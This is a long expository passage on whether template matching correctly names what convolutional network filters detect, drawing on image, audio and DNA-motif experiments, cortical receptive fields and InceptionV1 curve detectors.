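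Many different procedures produce Gabor-like filters, so finding these filters in a system is poor evidence for any one account of how that system works. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* draws this conclusion about the brain, considering the resemblance intriguing but not strong evidence that the cortex does sparse coding. The same caution applies to a trained network whose filters look like those of the cortex.

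*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) tested what makes filters local. The study generated artificial 28×28 images with sharp edges and trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell coarse textures from fine ones. Every neuron received the whole image as input, so nothing in the design forced its weights to be local. After training, about half the neurons had large weights only in one small region, and the rest had weights that formed waves across the image.

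They then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same covariances but no sharp edges. The network still learned the task almost as well, but all its neurons had wave-like weights. Pairwise statistics were therefore not enough to produce local filters in this network. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the local patterns strongly resembled a convolutional network's filters, which kept much the same shape at widths from 9 to 59 pixels.

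These experiments explain locality better than they explain edge detection. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) analyses a minimal version of the same model and finds that both the covariances and the distribution of individual pixel values affect whether weights become local. But the model's filters have no preferred orientation, so they lack a defining property of a Gabor function.

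In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 images with 90% of the pixels removed learned first-layer filters that all had their large weights at the centre. When the share of removed pixels varied at random, the network learned a mix of these filters and ordinary-looking ones. The image categories were the same throughout, so changing the pixels was enough to change the filters' shapes.

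Edge filters may not require many training images. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports first-layer units that respond strongly to oriented edges in a network trained without labels on a single image. The network could not have learned from that image what most kinds of objects look like.

### The argument from architecture

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, propose that the cause is convolution itself. An *oriented bandpass filter* responds to stripes of a certain spacing and direction, and a Gabor function is the standard example. Their argument starts from a theorem and ends with a prediction about learning:

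1. If the input to a convolution is an endless wave, the output is the same wave with a different strength and position. In mathematical terms, waves are the *eigenfunctions* of convolution.
2. Waves are therefore a natural set of building blocks for describing what a convolution does to any input.
3. An endless wave has no location, while a network's filters are small. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades towards the edges makes it local.
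4. With a Gaussian window, the result is a Gabor function.
5. Training pushes a network to represent as much of its input as possible, so its filters should become windowed waves in every layer, whatever the training data.

The first four steps are sound, but the fifth does not follow from them. A wave keeps its shape when it passes through any kernel, including a box blur or a grid of random numbers, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one kernel to another. Filters other than windowed waves can also represent every input. Nine shift kernels, each copying a different pixel, capture everything in a 3×3 patch, and so do nine random kernels in almost every case. The fifth step therefore needs some property of training, separate from the theorem, that favours windowed waves.

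Hadji and Wildes fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in public versions of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. They adjusted the function's frequency, direction and width to minimise the root-mean-square difference between its weights and the learned ones. Most errors were below 0.1, and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later layers. They judged the fits to be good because adding about 6% noise to an ideal Gabor-like filter produced an error of 0.04.

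This measure has a serious weakness, because the error depends on the size of the weights and Hadji and Wildes do not describe rescaling the filters before the fit. He initialisation, a common starting scheme, gives weights a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of weights that feed one output. This is about 0.021 for a 3×3 layer with 512 input channels. A template of all zeros would therefore fit that layer's random starting weights with an error of about 0.021, which is lower than the 0.04 used for comparison.

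The same formula could explain a pattern in the errors. It gives starting weights of about 0.27 for the first layer of VGG16, 0.12 for ResNet50 and 0.07 for AlexNet, and the first-layer errors follow the same order, with VGG16 the highest. Deeper layers have more input channels and so smaller starting weights, and the errors drop sharply after the first layer. Hadji and Wildes see the drop as a sign of more strongly oriented structure, but smaller weights alone could produce it. This explanation is only plausible, because trained weights differ from starting weights. Computing a Pearson correlation for each fit, and repeating the fits on untrained filters, would test it.

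The template also covers more shapes than its name suggests. At a frequency of zero it becomes a plain Gaussian blob, which has no orientation. On a 3×3 grid, its adjustable settings give it considerable freedom to match the filter's nine weights.

Even perfect fits would not rule out the image-statistics account, because all three networks learned from photographs, and both explanations then predict wave-like filters. Evidence from networks that learn from noise could distinguish the two, and Hadji and Wildes cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work as an example. Linsker's layered model developed oriented filters from random input, but modern networks are trained with backpropagation, while his model used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

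Noise also stops being independent once a layer has smoothed it. After a 3×3 box blur, adjacent outputs share six of their nine inputs and have a correlation of 0.67. A second layer therefore receives input with image-like correlations, and the three-pixel argument applies to it. Oriented filters in the deeper layers of a noise-trained network could still come from input statistics that the architecture created.

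Architecture alone does not easily explain Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, in which local filters emerged in a network without convolution and disappeared when the sharp edges were removed from the data. But architecture does contribute. A convolutional filter slides across the whole picture, so it learns from patches at every position, which makes the covariances position-independent. The size of the grid also limits how far a filter can spread.

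### Shapes present before training

Audio research has the clearest examples of filters that keep their starting shape. Many speech systems first split sound into frequency bands spaced according to the *mel scale*, which approximates how people perceive pitch. A *learnable filterbank* lets training adjust these bands. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) describes an early version that started from the mel filters and trained them together with the rest of the network. If the trained bands are still close to the mel scale, the reason may be that they started there, so the match doesn't by itself show that the scale suits the task.

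Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested this by varying the filters' starting frequencies. They used 40 filters, each a wave under a Gaussian window, and training could adjust only each filter's centre frequency and bandwidth. The centre frequencies started on the mel scale, on the similar Bark scale, at equal spacing ("linear") or at random. They trained one network to detect speech in noisy recordings and another to identify 397 bird species.

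To measure movement, Anderson and colleagues compared the frequency response of each filter before and after training using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. The scores below are for the trained filterbanks:

| Start | Speech: mean movement | Speech: F1 score | Birds: mean movement | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
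| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

Most of the trained filterbanks still looked much like their starting points. If the task had determined the filters, all four starts should have led to similar filters and similar scores. The main exception was the random start on birdsong, which moved towards equal spacing. The mel filters stayed close to the mel scale even though equal spacing worked better on both tasks, so their final shape is not evidence that the mel scale was best. The distances can overstate how far a filter moved, because a small shift in frequency can produce a large distance for a narrow band.

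Better optimisation might reduce this dependence, and how much it hurts performance varies with the task. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) reports that random starts did nearly as well as mel starts at classifying a broad range of sounds. Anderson and colleagues' filters are band-pass because their formula requires it, but *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* describes earlier work in which a convolutional network trained on raw sound waves also tended to learn band-pass filters in its first layer.

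Image filters usually start from independent random weights, so something else must produce their final shapes. Starting weights become a concern when researchers give them structure, as Trockman and colleagues did. They drew starting filters from the covariance of a trained network, and also wrote down a covariance that requires no trained network. It makes neighbouring weights similar, gives central weights more variance and subtracts a fixed central bump. A single width controls all three effects and grows with depth, as it seems to in trained networks.

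Filters drawn from this formula are smooth and centred before they have seen an image. After 50 epochs of training on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny had these accuracies:

| Starting filters | Filters trained | Filters never updated |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | 76.0% | 64.2% |
| Structured covariance | 77.1% | 75.2% |

With the structured start, training the filters added only about two percentage points to accuracy. Someone surveying the network whose filters were never updated could still find blobs and lopsided, edge-like patterns, none of which came from training. The structured start does not always help. It lowered the accuracy of the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto by about two points when the filters were trained, and it worked poorly for 3×3 filters, which Trockman and colleagues suspect have a fundamentally different structure.

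Their transfer experiments suggest that the general shape depends little on the particular network. Covariances from a ConvMixer with 32 filters per layer gave a 256-filter ConvMixer a better start than covariances from a network of its own size. Covariances from 8 layers also worked well when stretched to 32, as did covariances from ImageNet networks when used in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing each covariance with a simpler version, in which rows and columns contribute separately, slightly improved the results. This simpler version has the same form as the common model of pixel correlations, and its components are products of one-dimensional patterns such as blurs and edges.

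### Comparisons that isolate the task

Comparing a network before and after training rules out the starting weights as the cause of a shape if the shape was absent at the start. Babaiee and colleagues found this kind of evidence in a ConvMixer, where matching filters gradually became more common during training. Retraining from other random weights shows that the result is repeatable. Neither comparison separates the effect of the task from that of the images, because the task and images stay the same in both.

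Training a different architecture on the same data tests whether a shape depends on one design. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 between VGG11 and ResNet18 suggest that much of the first-layer profile does not depend on one design, though both networks are convolutional. The experiment with missing pixels changed the images instead, which tests whether the shape depends on their statistics.

To isolate the effect of the task, researchers have to change the labels and keep the images, architecture and starting weights the same. If a shape appears with real labels but not with random ones, that is good evidence that the network learned it for the task. In Chowers and Weiss's results on CIFAR-10, profiles from two networks trained with real labels correlate at 0.99, while profiles from real and random labels correlate at 0.90, so the task may have a small effect. Part of that gap could come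 from how long each network trained, because the profile in their formula changes with the number of steps. A fair comparison would examine several stages of training.

The corresponding experiment for the master key filters would be to train a ConvNeXt V2 on ImageNet photographs with shuffled labels and score its depthwise filters against the same eight patterns. The outcome could differ from the first-layer results, because depthwise filters receive the outputs of earlier layers, and training on real labels changes those outputs too. If the eight patterns still appeared, finding them in so many networks would be little evidence of how those networks recognise objects.

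## Tests in which the true feature is known

Researchers can plant known patterns in artificial training data, train a network to detect them, and compare its filters with a template bank. Because they know which patterns they planted, they can count two kinds of error: filters that match a template nobody planted, and planted patterns that the network detects although no single filter matches them. Researchers can't do this with photographs, because nobody has a list of the features that a network needs to classify them. The most complete examples of these tests come from networks that analyze DNA sequences.

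### Motifs and position weight matrices

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short stretches of it, and each factor prefers certain sequences. The AP-1 group, for example, binds to TGACTCA and TGAGTCA. A *motif* describes such a preference by giving the probability of each letter at each position. To search for a motif, biologists usually convert each probability p into log₂(p/0.25), which compares it with the letter's chance in random DNA. The converted grid is a *position weight matrix*. Three invented positions show the conversion:

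| Letter | Position that needs T | Position that accepts C or G | Position that accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 → −3.06 | 0.03 → −3.06 | 0.25 → 0 |
| C | 0.03 → −3.06 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.25 → 0 |
| G | 0.03 → −3.06 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.25 → 0 |
| T | 0.91 → 1.86 | 0.03 → −3.06 | 0.25 → 0 |

A first-layer filter can hold this kind of grid. The network receives a sequence as four channels, one per letter, with a 1 where that letter occurs and a 0 elsewhere. A filter 19 letters wide has 4 × 19 weights, and at each position it adds up the weights that match the letters beneath it. If the weights are those of a position weight matrix, the output is the logarithm of how many times more likely the stretch is under the motif than in random DNA.

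This encoding avoids the problem that image filters have with local brightness. Each position in DNA holds exactly one letter, so adding a constant to every weight shifts every output by the same amount, which the bias can cancel.

Unlike hand-made templates, these also summarise laboratory measurements. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) used motifs from the CIS-BP database, which come from experiments on proteins bound to DNA in cells or test tubes. A filter that matches such a motif resembles the binding preference of a real protein.

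### From a filter to a named motif

The weights of a trained filter need not be log-probabilities, so researchers usually convert the filter into a motif by running it on data. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, did this in four steps:

1. Slide the filter along every test sequence and find its strongest response in each.
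2. Discard the sequences where that response is below 70% of the filter's highest possible output.
3. Cut out the stretch of DNA behind each remaining response and line the stretches up.
4. Calculate how often each letter occurs in each column.

The resulting motif describes the sequences that activate the filter, so it depends on the test data as well as the weights. Selecting those sequences creates some structure even if the filter has learned nothing. *QTFPred*, which presents a model for predicting where factors bind, measured this structure by its information content, which is 0 bits for a column in which all letters are equally common and 2 bits for a column with only one letter. Over 16 positions, motifs from filters trained on one factor's binding sites had 5.68 bits, and motifs from untrained filters had 3.58.

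The usual tool for naming the motif is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*. It scores each pair of aligned columns, for instance by Pearson correlation, and adds up the scores. It does this at every offset between the two motifs and for both strands of the DNA, because the strands carry complementary letters in opposite directions and every binding site can therefore be written as two sequences. It builds the null distribution from the scores of each query column against every column in the database.

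If P* is the smallest p-value among N alignments of two motifs, the p-value for the pair is 1 − (1 − P*)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the number of motifs in the database gives the *E-value*, the number of equally good matches expected by chance. For example, if the best of 50 alignments has a p-value of 1 in 100,000, the pair's p-value is 0.0005. Medina and Benton (2026), in *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes*, searched a database of 1,595 motifs. In a database of that size, the E-value would be 0.8, and chance alone would produce at least one match that good in about 55% of searches.

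Gupta and colleagues tested the p-values on 291,000 comparisons with shuffled motifs and found them rarely wrong by more than a factor of two. *DeepGeSeq*, which describes a software library for such networks, reports matches at a p-value cut-off of 0.05. Unless researchers correct for database size, that cut-off would allow about 80 chance matches per filter in a database of 1,595 motifs.

### Matches on real DNA

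Kelley and colleagues trained a network with 300 first-layer filters to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins in 164 cell types. They found that 45% of the filters matched a motif in the CIS-BP database, at a threshold that should keep false matches to about a tenth of all matches. Twelve filters covered variants and overlapping parts of the 19-letter motif of the protein CTCF. Many of the filters without a significant match contained part of a known motif, and others responded to the DNA's general composition, such as a high share of G and C.

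Later studies report similar match rates. In *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site*, 160 of 320 filters matched a motif in JASPAR, another public database, and 36 of them matched CTCF. *EPIPDLF*, a study of contacts between distant parts of the genome, treats close agreement with JASPAR as proof that the learned patterns are biologically significant, but tests on real DNA cannot establish this because nobody has the full list of motifs that the network needs. A filter may match a motif and still contribute nothing to the predictions, or it may hold half of an essential motif without matching anything in the database.

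### Whole motifs and fragments

Koo and Eddy used synthetic sequences so that they would know the true motifs. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from those of 12 transcription factors. They trained a network to predict which of the 12 were present. Its first layer had 30 filters, each 19 letters wide, which is enough to cover a whole motif, and its second convolutional layer had 128 filters.

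*Max pooling* between those layers divided each filter's output into windows and kept only the largest value in each. Koo and Eddy varied the window size and adjusted the pooling after the second layer to keep the rest of the network the same size. They compared the first-layer filters with all vertebrate motifs in JASPAR and, separately, with the planted ones. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that the network ranks a sequence with a motif above one without it.

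| Pooling window | Accuracy | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The networks with pooling windows of 1 (no pooling) and 25 are equally accurate, but their filters look very different. Koo and Eddy trained five copies of each network, which gives 150 filters per row. Without pooling, 36 of the 150 filters matched something in the database, but only one matched a planted motif, so 97% of the filters that received a name received the wrong one. With a window of 4, 72% of the names were wrong, and with a window of 25, less than 1% were.

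Chance explains only part of this. Koo and Eddy accepted E-values up to 0.1, so chance should give a match to at most about one filter in ten, and the rate without pooling was more than twice that. A likely reason is that the filters held fragments of the planted motifs, and short fragments also occur in the motifs of other factors. A stricter correction for multiple comparisons would not remove such matches, because the resemblance is real.

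### Why the filters hold fragments

Suppose one filter detects GTG and another detects CAC. A second layer can combine their outputs to detect CACGTG, GTGCAC, or the two fragments with a gap between them, as long as it receives the position of each fragment. Small pooling windows preserve that information. Once the second layer can assemble the motifs, the network's errors are small, so training does little to extend the first-layer fragments. Large windows make the positions less precise, so the network can do well only if single filters detect whole motifs.

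Koo and Eddy checked this explanation by blocking the assembly in other ways. In one network, they kept the small window of 2 but made the second-layer filters only one position wide, so those filters could not combine neighbouring responses. The share of first-layer filters that matched planted motifs rose from 0.7% to 75%. In another network, they used overlapping windows of 50 letters, with a new window starting every two letters. The output was as long as with small windows, but each value could have come from anywhere in its 50-letter window. In that network, 89% of first-layer filters matched planted motifs, although accuracy fell to 0.921.

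They also found the missing motifs in the second layer of the network without pooling, where 85% of the filters matched a planted motif. When they added a third convolutional layer before the first pooling step, 89% of the third-layer filters matched a whole motif, compared with less than 1% in each of the first two layers.

A network can use a feature that none of its first-layer filters matches. The clearest case is a network whose first-layer filters were only three letters wide, too short to hold most of the planted motifs. None of the filters matched a motif, but with small pooling windows the network still reached an accuracy of 0.968, so an analyst who looked only at the first layer would miss every feature the network uses.

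The pattern held when Koo and Eddy trained the networks on real sequences bound by the same 12 factors. Without pooling, 2% of the first-layer filters matched one of those factors' motifs, and 75% did with a pooling window of 25. Accuracy was slightly higher without pooling (0.918 against 0.903). On real DNA, though, a match to another factor's motif is not necessarily an error, because other proteins often bind nearby.

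### The effect of the nonlinearity

Like pooling, the activation function affects whether filters match planted motifs. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, replaced the ReLU after the first layer with an exponential function. On the same kind of planted data, about 94% of the filters then matched planted motifs in a network with small pooling windows, and 95% did in a deeper network. With ReLUs, almost no filters matched planted motifs in either network. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, 37% of the filters in the first network matched a motif in JASPAR, but the vast majority of those matches were to unplanted motifs.

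The proposed explanation is that an exponential magnifies background noise so much that later layers cannot correct for it, so the filters have to suppress the noise themselves. Magnification alone is not enough to produce whole motifs, since a ReLU with a slope of 400 did not produce them. On real DNA, the exponential raised the share of relevant matches in the deeper network from 1% to 58%.

Classification performance was broadly similar in these comparisons. The share of filters that match a database therefore depends as much on the network's design as on what it has learned, and a low share is poor evidence that a network has failed to learn the relevant biological features.

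### How many planted motifs were found

Many filters can match the same motif, so the share of filters that match a motif can differ from the share of motifs found. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, counted the motifs found. They planted known combinations of motifs in six artificial datasets and trained a standard convolutional network with eight first-layer filters on each. They also trained their own design, ARGMINN, which penalises filters for responding to overlapping stretches of DNA.

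Tseng and colleagues list 11 planted motifs across the six datasets, counting one motif twice because it appears in two of them. By their count, the standard network found all 11, but some of the matches were very weak. They report the strength of each match as −log₁₀ q, where q is the expected share of false matches among all matches at least that good. One of the 11 had a strength of 0.428, or q ≈ 0.37. A recount from their published values gives the standard network 8 motifs at q ≤ 0.1 and 5 at q ≤ 0.01. ARGMINN's filters matched all 11 at both limits.

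The standard networks also produced 22 motifs that resembled nothing in the planted set, from at most 48 filters, while ARGMINN produced none. Part of the difference comes from how well the networks learned the task. On the dataset with that weakest match, the standard network classified 77% of the sequences correctly and ARGMINN 88%. But on the simplest dataset, which had a single planted motif, their accuracy was nearly equal (89% and 90%), and the match strength was still 1.6 for the standard network and 10.9 for ARGMINN.

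### Perfect matches that the network ignores

All these experiments leave open whether a matching filter affects the output. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) settles this by construction. The study uses 32 random eight-letter motifs and a network with 32 hand-written filters, each an exact copy of one motif. The motifs and filters fall into four groups of eight:

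| | Network uses the filter | Network ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Motif affects the true outcome | 8 | 8 |
| Motif has no effect on the true outcome | 8 | 8 |

Template matching gives all 32 filters a perfect score, although 16 of them have no influence on the network's output. Another 8 are *shortcuts*, which influence the output but respond to motifs irrelevant to the true outcome.

To separate the groups, the study gives each unit a relevance score by tracing each prediction backwards and estimating how much of it passed through that unit. It then tests whether a unit's score adds information about the true outcome beyond the other units' scores. With enough data, this test found the eight filters that were both used and informative, and made a false selection in about 5% of runs. Ranking the filters by relevance alone also selected shortcuts, whose motifs looked just as clean.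 In a version where some shortcut motifs tended to occur together with real ones, the test sometimes selected those shortcuts too. Because the network was written by hand, the experiment does not show how common ignored or misleading filters are in trained networks.

### What makes the answer known

Even when researchers plant the motifs themselves, some labels can be wrong, because a motif can also occur by chance in the background sequence. Tseng and colleagues calculate that a six-letter motif appears by chance in more than 12% of random 500-letter sequences, so they removed backgrounds with chance matches. Koo and Eddy kept such backgrounds, so some of their sequences contained a motif but were labeled as lacking it.

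The examples without the target also matter. In one of their datasets, Tseng and colleagues planted two half-motifs together in every positive sequence and only one of them in half of the negative sequences, so a network that learns a single half can't solve the task. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* tries to do something similar with pairs of motifs that are close together in positive sequences and far apart in negative ones. But the positive sequences receive three pairs and the negative ones only one to three single motifs, so a network could do fairly well by counting motifs. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that score individual letters. If a network can solve the task without the motif, a method's failure to find the motif may not be evidence against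 the method.

Artificial data can also make it too easy to name a filter. Koo and Eddy chose 12 motifs that differ clearly from one another, whereas real transcription factors often have relatives with nearly identical motifs. Medina and Benton used an evolutionary algorithm instead of a network to find motifs in real binding data for five factors. They counted separately whether the right factor was among the significant Tomtom matches and whether it was the best match. When motifs could be any length, neither their method nor an established one ranked the right factor above its closest relatives for two of the five, HNF4A and JUND. A filter could therefore learn such a motif perfectly and still be named after the wrong protein.

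### From DNA to images

Koo and Eddy point out that the small patterns a first layer can detect in DNA are often the features biologists want to find, whereas in photographs they are edges and textures, and the more informative shapes appear in later layers. A first-layer image filter is nearly always a fragment of something larger, so there is less reason to expect it to match a complete feature.

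The error rates from DNA networks do not apply directly to image networks. Koo and Eddy's backgrounds consisted of independent random letters, while neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and those correlations can produce edge-like filters even when the labels are random. Matches that have little to do with the task could therefore be more common in image networks. To measure the rate, researchers would have to plant patterns in backgrounds with the same correlations as photographs.

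The explanation for the fragments is more likely to carry over, since it depends only on whether later layers can combine neighbouring responses. In a ConvNeXt network, pointwise convolutions mix the channels after each depthwise filter but keep positions separate, and the next block's 7×7 filters can then combine nearby responses. If the explanation holds there, a single filter doesn't need to contain a whole feature.

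Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a feature in an image network by training a digit classifier to output "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond, though they used the network to test a comparison between whole networks. A convolutional network could learn to do the same with four ordinary edge filters, one for each side of the diamond, and a later layer that checks their arrangement. Template matching would identify all four filters correctly but miss the diamond.

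## Checking the name against what the unit responds to

A kernel's name describes arithmetic on a small grid of numbers. The unit's response also depends on what those numbers represent, what the layer adds to the result and which values pass the nonlinearity. An analyst can therefore name every kernel in a layer correctly and still be wrong about what its units respond to.

### Edge kernels beyond the first layer

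Suppose that a first layer applies the edge kernel −1, 0, 1 to a row of pixels, and a second layer applies the same kernel to the first layer's output:

| Picture | Brightness | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ramp | 10 20 30 40 50 60 70 80 90 | 20 20 20 20 20 20 20 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Edge | 10 10 10 10 50 50 50 50 50 | 0 0 40 40 0 0 0 | 40 40 −40 −40 0 |
| Thin line | 10 10 10 10 50 10 10 10 10 | 0 0 40 0 −40 0 0 | 40 0 −80 0 40 |

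Both kernels are edge kernels, but applying one after the other is equivalent to applying the single row 1, 0, −2, 0, 1, which is a line template. The second layer's largest response is −80, at the thin line, and the edge produces only half that. A ReLU between the layers would turn the first layer's −40 into zero. The line would then produce at most 40, positive or negative, the same as the edge, so the two could no longer be distinguished by the strength of the response.

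In deeper layers, the input channels may encode textures or parts of objects. The kernels can become easy to read once researchers know what the channels encode. In 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a convolutional network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. They found channels that store the network's plan. Each of these channels is assigned a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will later move in that direction.

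Once Taufeeque and colleagues had labelled the channels, they could interpret the kernels that connect them. The kernels encode how each move changes position, so they extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same kernels carry those values back along the path, which erases the last few steps of the path and allows another route to replace it.

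A template bank would probably have matched many such kernels to a shift, correctly. Shifting a map one square to the right extends the plan if the map marks where a box will be pushed right, but in a map of walls the same kernel would only put the walls in the wrong place.

### Kernels that cancel each other

In a standard convolution, the sum over input channels can cancel a kernel's response. Take a unit with two input channels, red and green. It has the Sobel x kernel on the red channel and the negative of that kernel on the green one. The Sobel kernel gives 160 at a vertical boundary where the values rise from 10 to 50, so the unit responds as follows:

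| Boundary, from left to right | Red kernel | Green kernel | Unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey to light grey | 160 | −160 | 0 |
| Dark red to bright red | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Green to red | 160 | 160 | 320 |

Each kernel matches the Sobel template perfectly, apart from sign. Yet the unit does not respond to an ordinary edge between dark and light grey, and it responds most strongly where one colour changes to another.

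How much this matters depends on how similar the channels are. Let the Sobel responses on the two channels have equal variance and a correlation ρ. The unit's output then correlates with the Sobel response on the red channel at

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If ρ is 0.95, as it might be for two colour channels in photographs, r is only 0.16. The unit's correlation with edges in overall brightness, the sum of the two channels, is exactly zero. Averaging the two kernels into a single grid would not help, because the average is zero everywhere.

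Cancellation can also create an edge detector from kernels that don't look like one. Suppose a unit's kernel for one channel has a single weight of −1 on the left pixel, and its kernel for another channel has a single weight of 1 on the right pixel. These kernels would both match shift templates. But if the two channels carry nearly the same values, the unit subtracts left from right and detects edges, which an analyst looking for Sobel kernels in this layer would miss.

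Depthwise filters avoid the problem only until the next pointwise layer. With 96 channels, each pointwise output is a weighted sum of 96 filtered maps, and any two of those maps can cancel in the same way. An analyst needs the pointwise weights and the correlations between the maps to tell whether they do.

### What the nonlinearity keeps

A template that describes a unit's weighted sum perfectly can still be a poor guide to its output. If the sum follows a normal distribution and the ReLU passes the upper half, the output correlates with the sum at 0.86. If a negative bias means that only the top 11% passes, the correlation falls to 0.54. In this example, the template and the bias together predict the output exactly, but the template alone doesn't show which patches produce a response.

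Later layers can undo part of this selection. Suppose one unit has the Sobel x kernel, another has its negative, and a ReLU follows each. A later unit that adds their outputs responds equally to dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges, while one that subtracts one output from the other recovers the original signed response. Only the next layer's weights show which of these functions the network uses the pair for.

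### Gabor functions in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with cells in the visual cortex, whose weights they could not read. In 1987, Judson Jones and Larry Palmer estimated the receptive fields of simple cells in cats by flashing small bright and dark spots at many positions and recording when each cell fired. They then fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to each receptive field by least squares. The residuals had no visible spatial structure and were statistically indistinguishable from random error.

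They also repeated the measurement by showing the cells striped patterns, fitted Gabor functions to those responses separately, and compared the two sets of parameters. Most of the parameters agreed closely, as they should if a cell adds up its input roughly linearly. This supports the name "Gabor" better than a high score on one map does, because the first Gabor fits predicted responses to pictures not used in making them.

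A Gabor function with a free position and two widths has eight adjustable numbers, and such a residual test needs a filter with many more weights than that. The test therefore suits a 7×7 filter, which has 49 weights, but not a 3×3 filter, which has nine.

Good fits to single cells did not show why the cells have these shapes. In 2002, Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaques and also found that Gabor functions described them well. He then compared the mix of widths and stripe counts across the whole population with the mix in filters produced by sparse coding and independent component analysis. Both theories predicted filters with more stripes than the real cells had, and neither predicted the blob-like cells with weak orientation preferences that are common in monkeys. The theories had looked successful because their filters, like the cells, resembled Gabor functions.

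In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that the standard models accounted for roughly 40% of the variance in cells' responses to natural scenes. They also estimated that experiments had fairly sampled only about 40% of the kinds of cell, because electrodes tend to pick up large, active neurons. Multiplying the two gives 16%, and they concluded that about 85% of the function of the primary visual cortex remained unexplained. The sampling figure is more a judgement than a measurement, so the total is only a rough estimate. But the variance figure alone shows that a model can fit responses to flashed spots well and still predict responses to natural scenes poorly.

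Researchers can do this test more cleanly on an artificial network. The same picture always produces the same output, so they cannot blame a bad prediction on noise, and they do not need to sample only the most active units.

### Measuring a curve detector

In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the curve detectors of InceptionV1. They concentrated on one unit in layer 3b, a few convolutions above the image. Its weighted sum before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires at 11% of positions.

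Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The groups were curves in the unit's preferred direction, imperfect curves, patches without a curve, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The patches came in equal numbers from each range of activation, so that strong responses, which are rare, were well represented. The groups separated clearly by activation. Good curves produced the strongest responses, and curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative sums.

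Weak responses were harder to interpret, but they matter because they are far more common than strong ones. The researchers weighted each range of activation by its strength and frequency to find its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. Many of the remaining patches appeared to contain faint curves when the researchers visualised which earlier units had excited the detector. This check is partly circular, because some of those earlier units are curve detectors themselves and their visualisations contain curves. The 55% figure is safer because it comes from labels made without that information.

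The researchers used artificial drawings to vary a curve's direction and radius while keeping everything else the same. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation as high as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or fill made little difference.

The researchers also drew shapes that the looser name "edge" would cover. A unit that responded to anything at the right orientation would respond to a sharp corner as strongly as to an arc. The curve detector responded partially when one side of the corner lined up with its preferred curve, and more strongly as the researchers rounded the corner. This increase is evidence for "curve" over "edge". The unit also responded to some straight edges, which are the limiting case of a curve with a very large radius.

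The tests also showed that changes in a drawing's direction or radius that were barely visible to a person could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore describes the broad pattern of the responses well but does not predict every response.

### Curves without a unit of their own

Cammarata and colleagues saw gaps in the range of directions that the curve detectors in layer 3b cover. They suggested that units which respond to curves in two very different directions partly explain these gaps.

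In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing curves with sparse autoencoders, which other researchers have applied to language models. Each direction in the learned dictionary is a pattern of activity across many units, and a penalty keeps most directions inactive, or nearly so, at any one position. Gorton trained the autoencoders on activity from ImageNet photographs, sampling ten positions in each image, for five billion samples in total. For layer 3b, Gorton used only the units with 5×5 filters, which include most of the curve detectors.

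Some of the learned directions closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps between those detectors. Gorton measured both with the same kind of artificial curves as in the 2020 study, so the comparison does not depend on impressions of a few photographs. No single unit represents the directions that fill the gaps, so an analyst who scores kernels one unit at a time has no filter to score for them.

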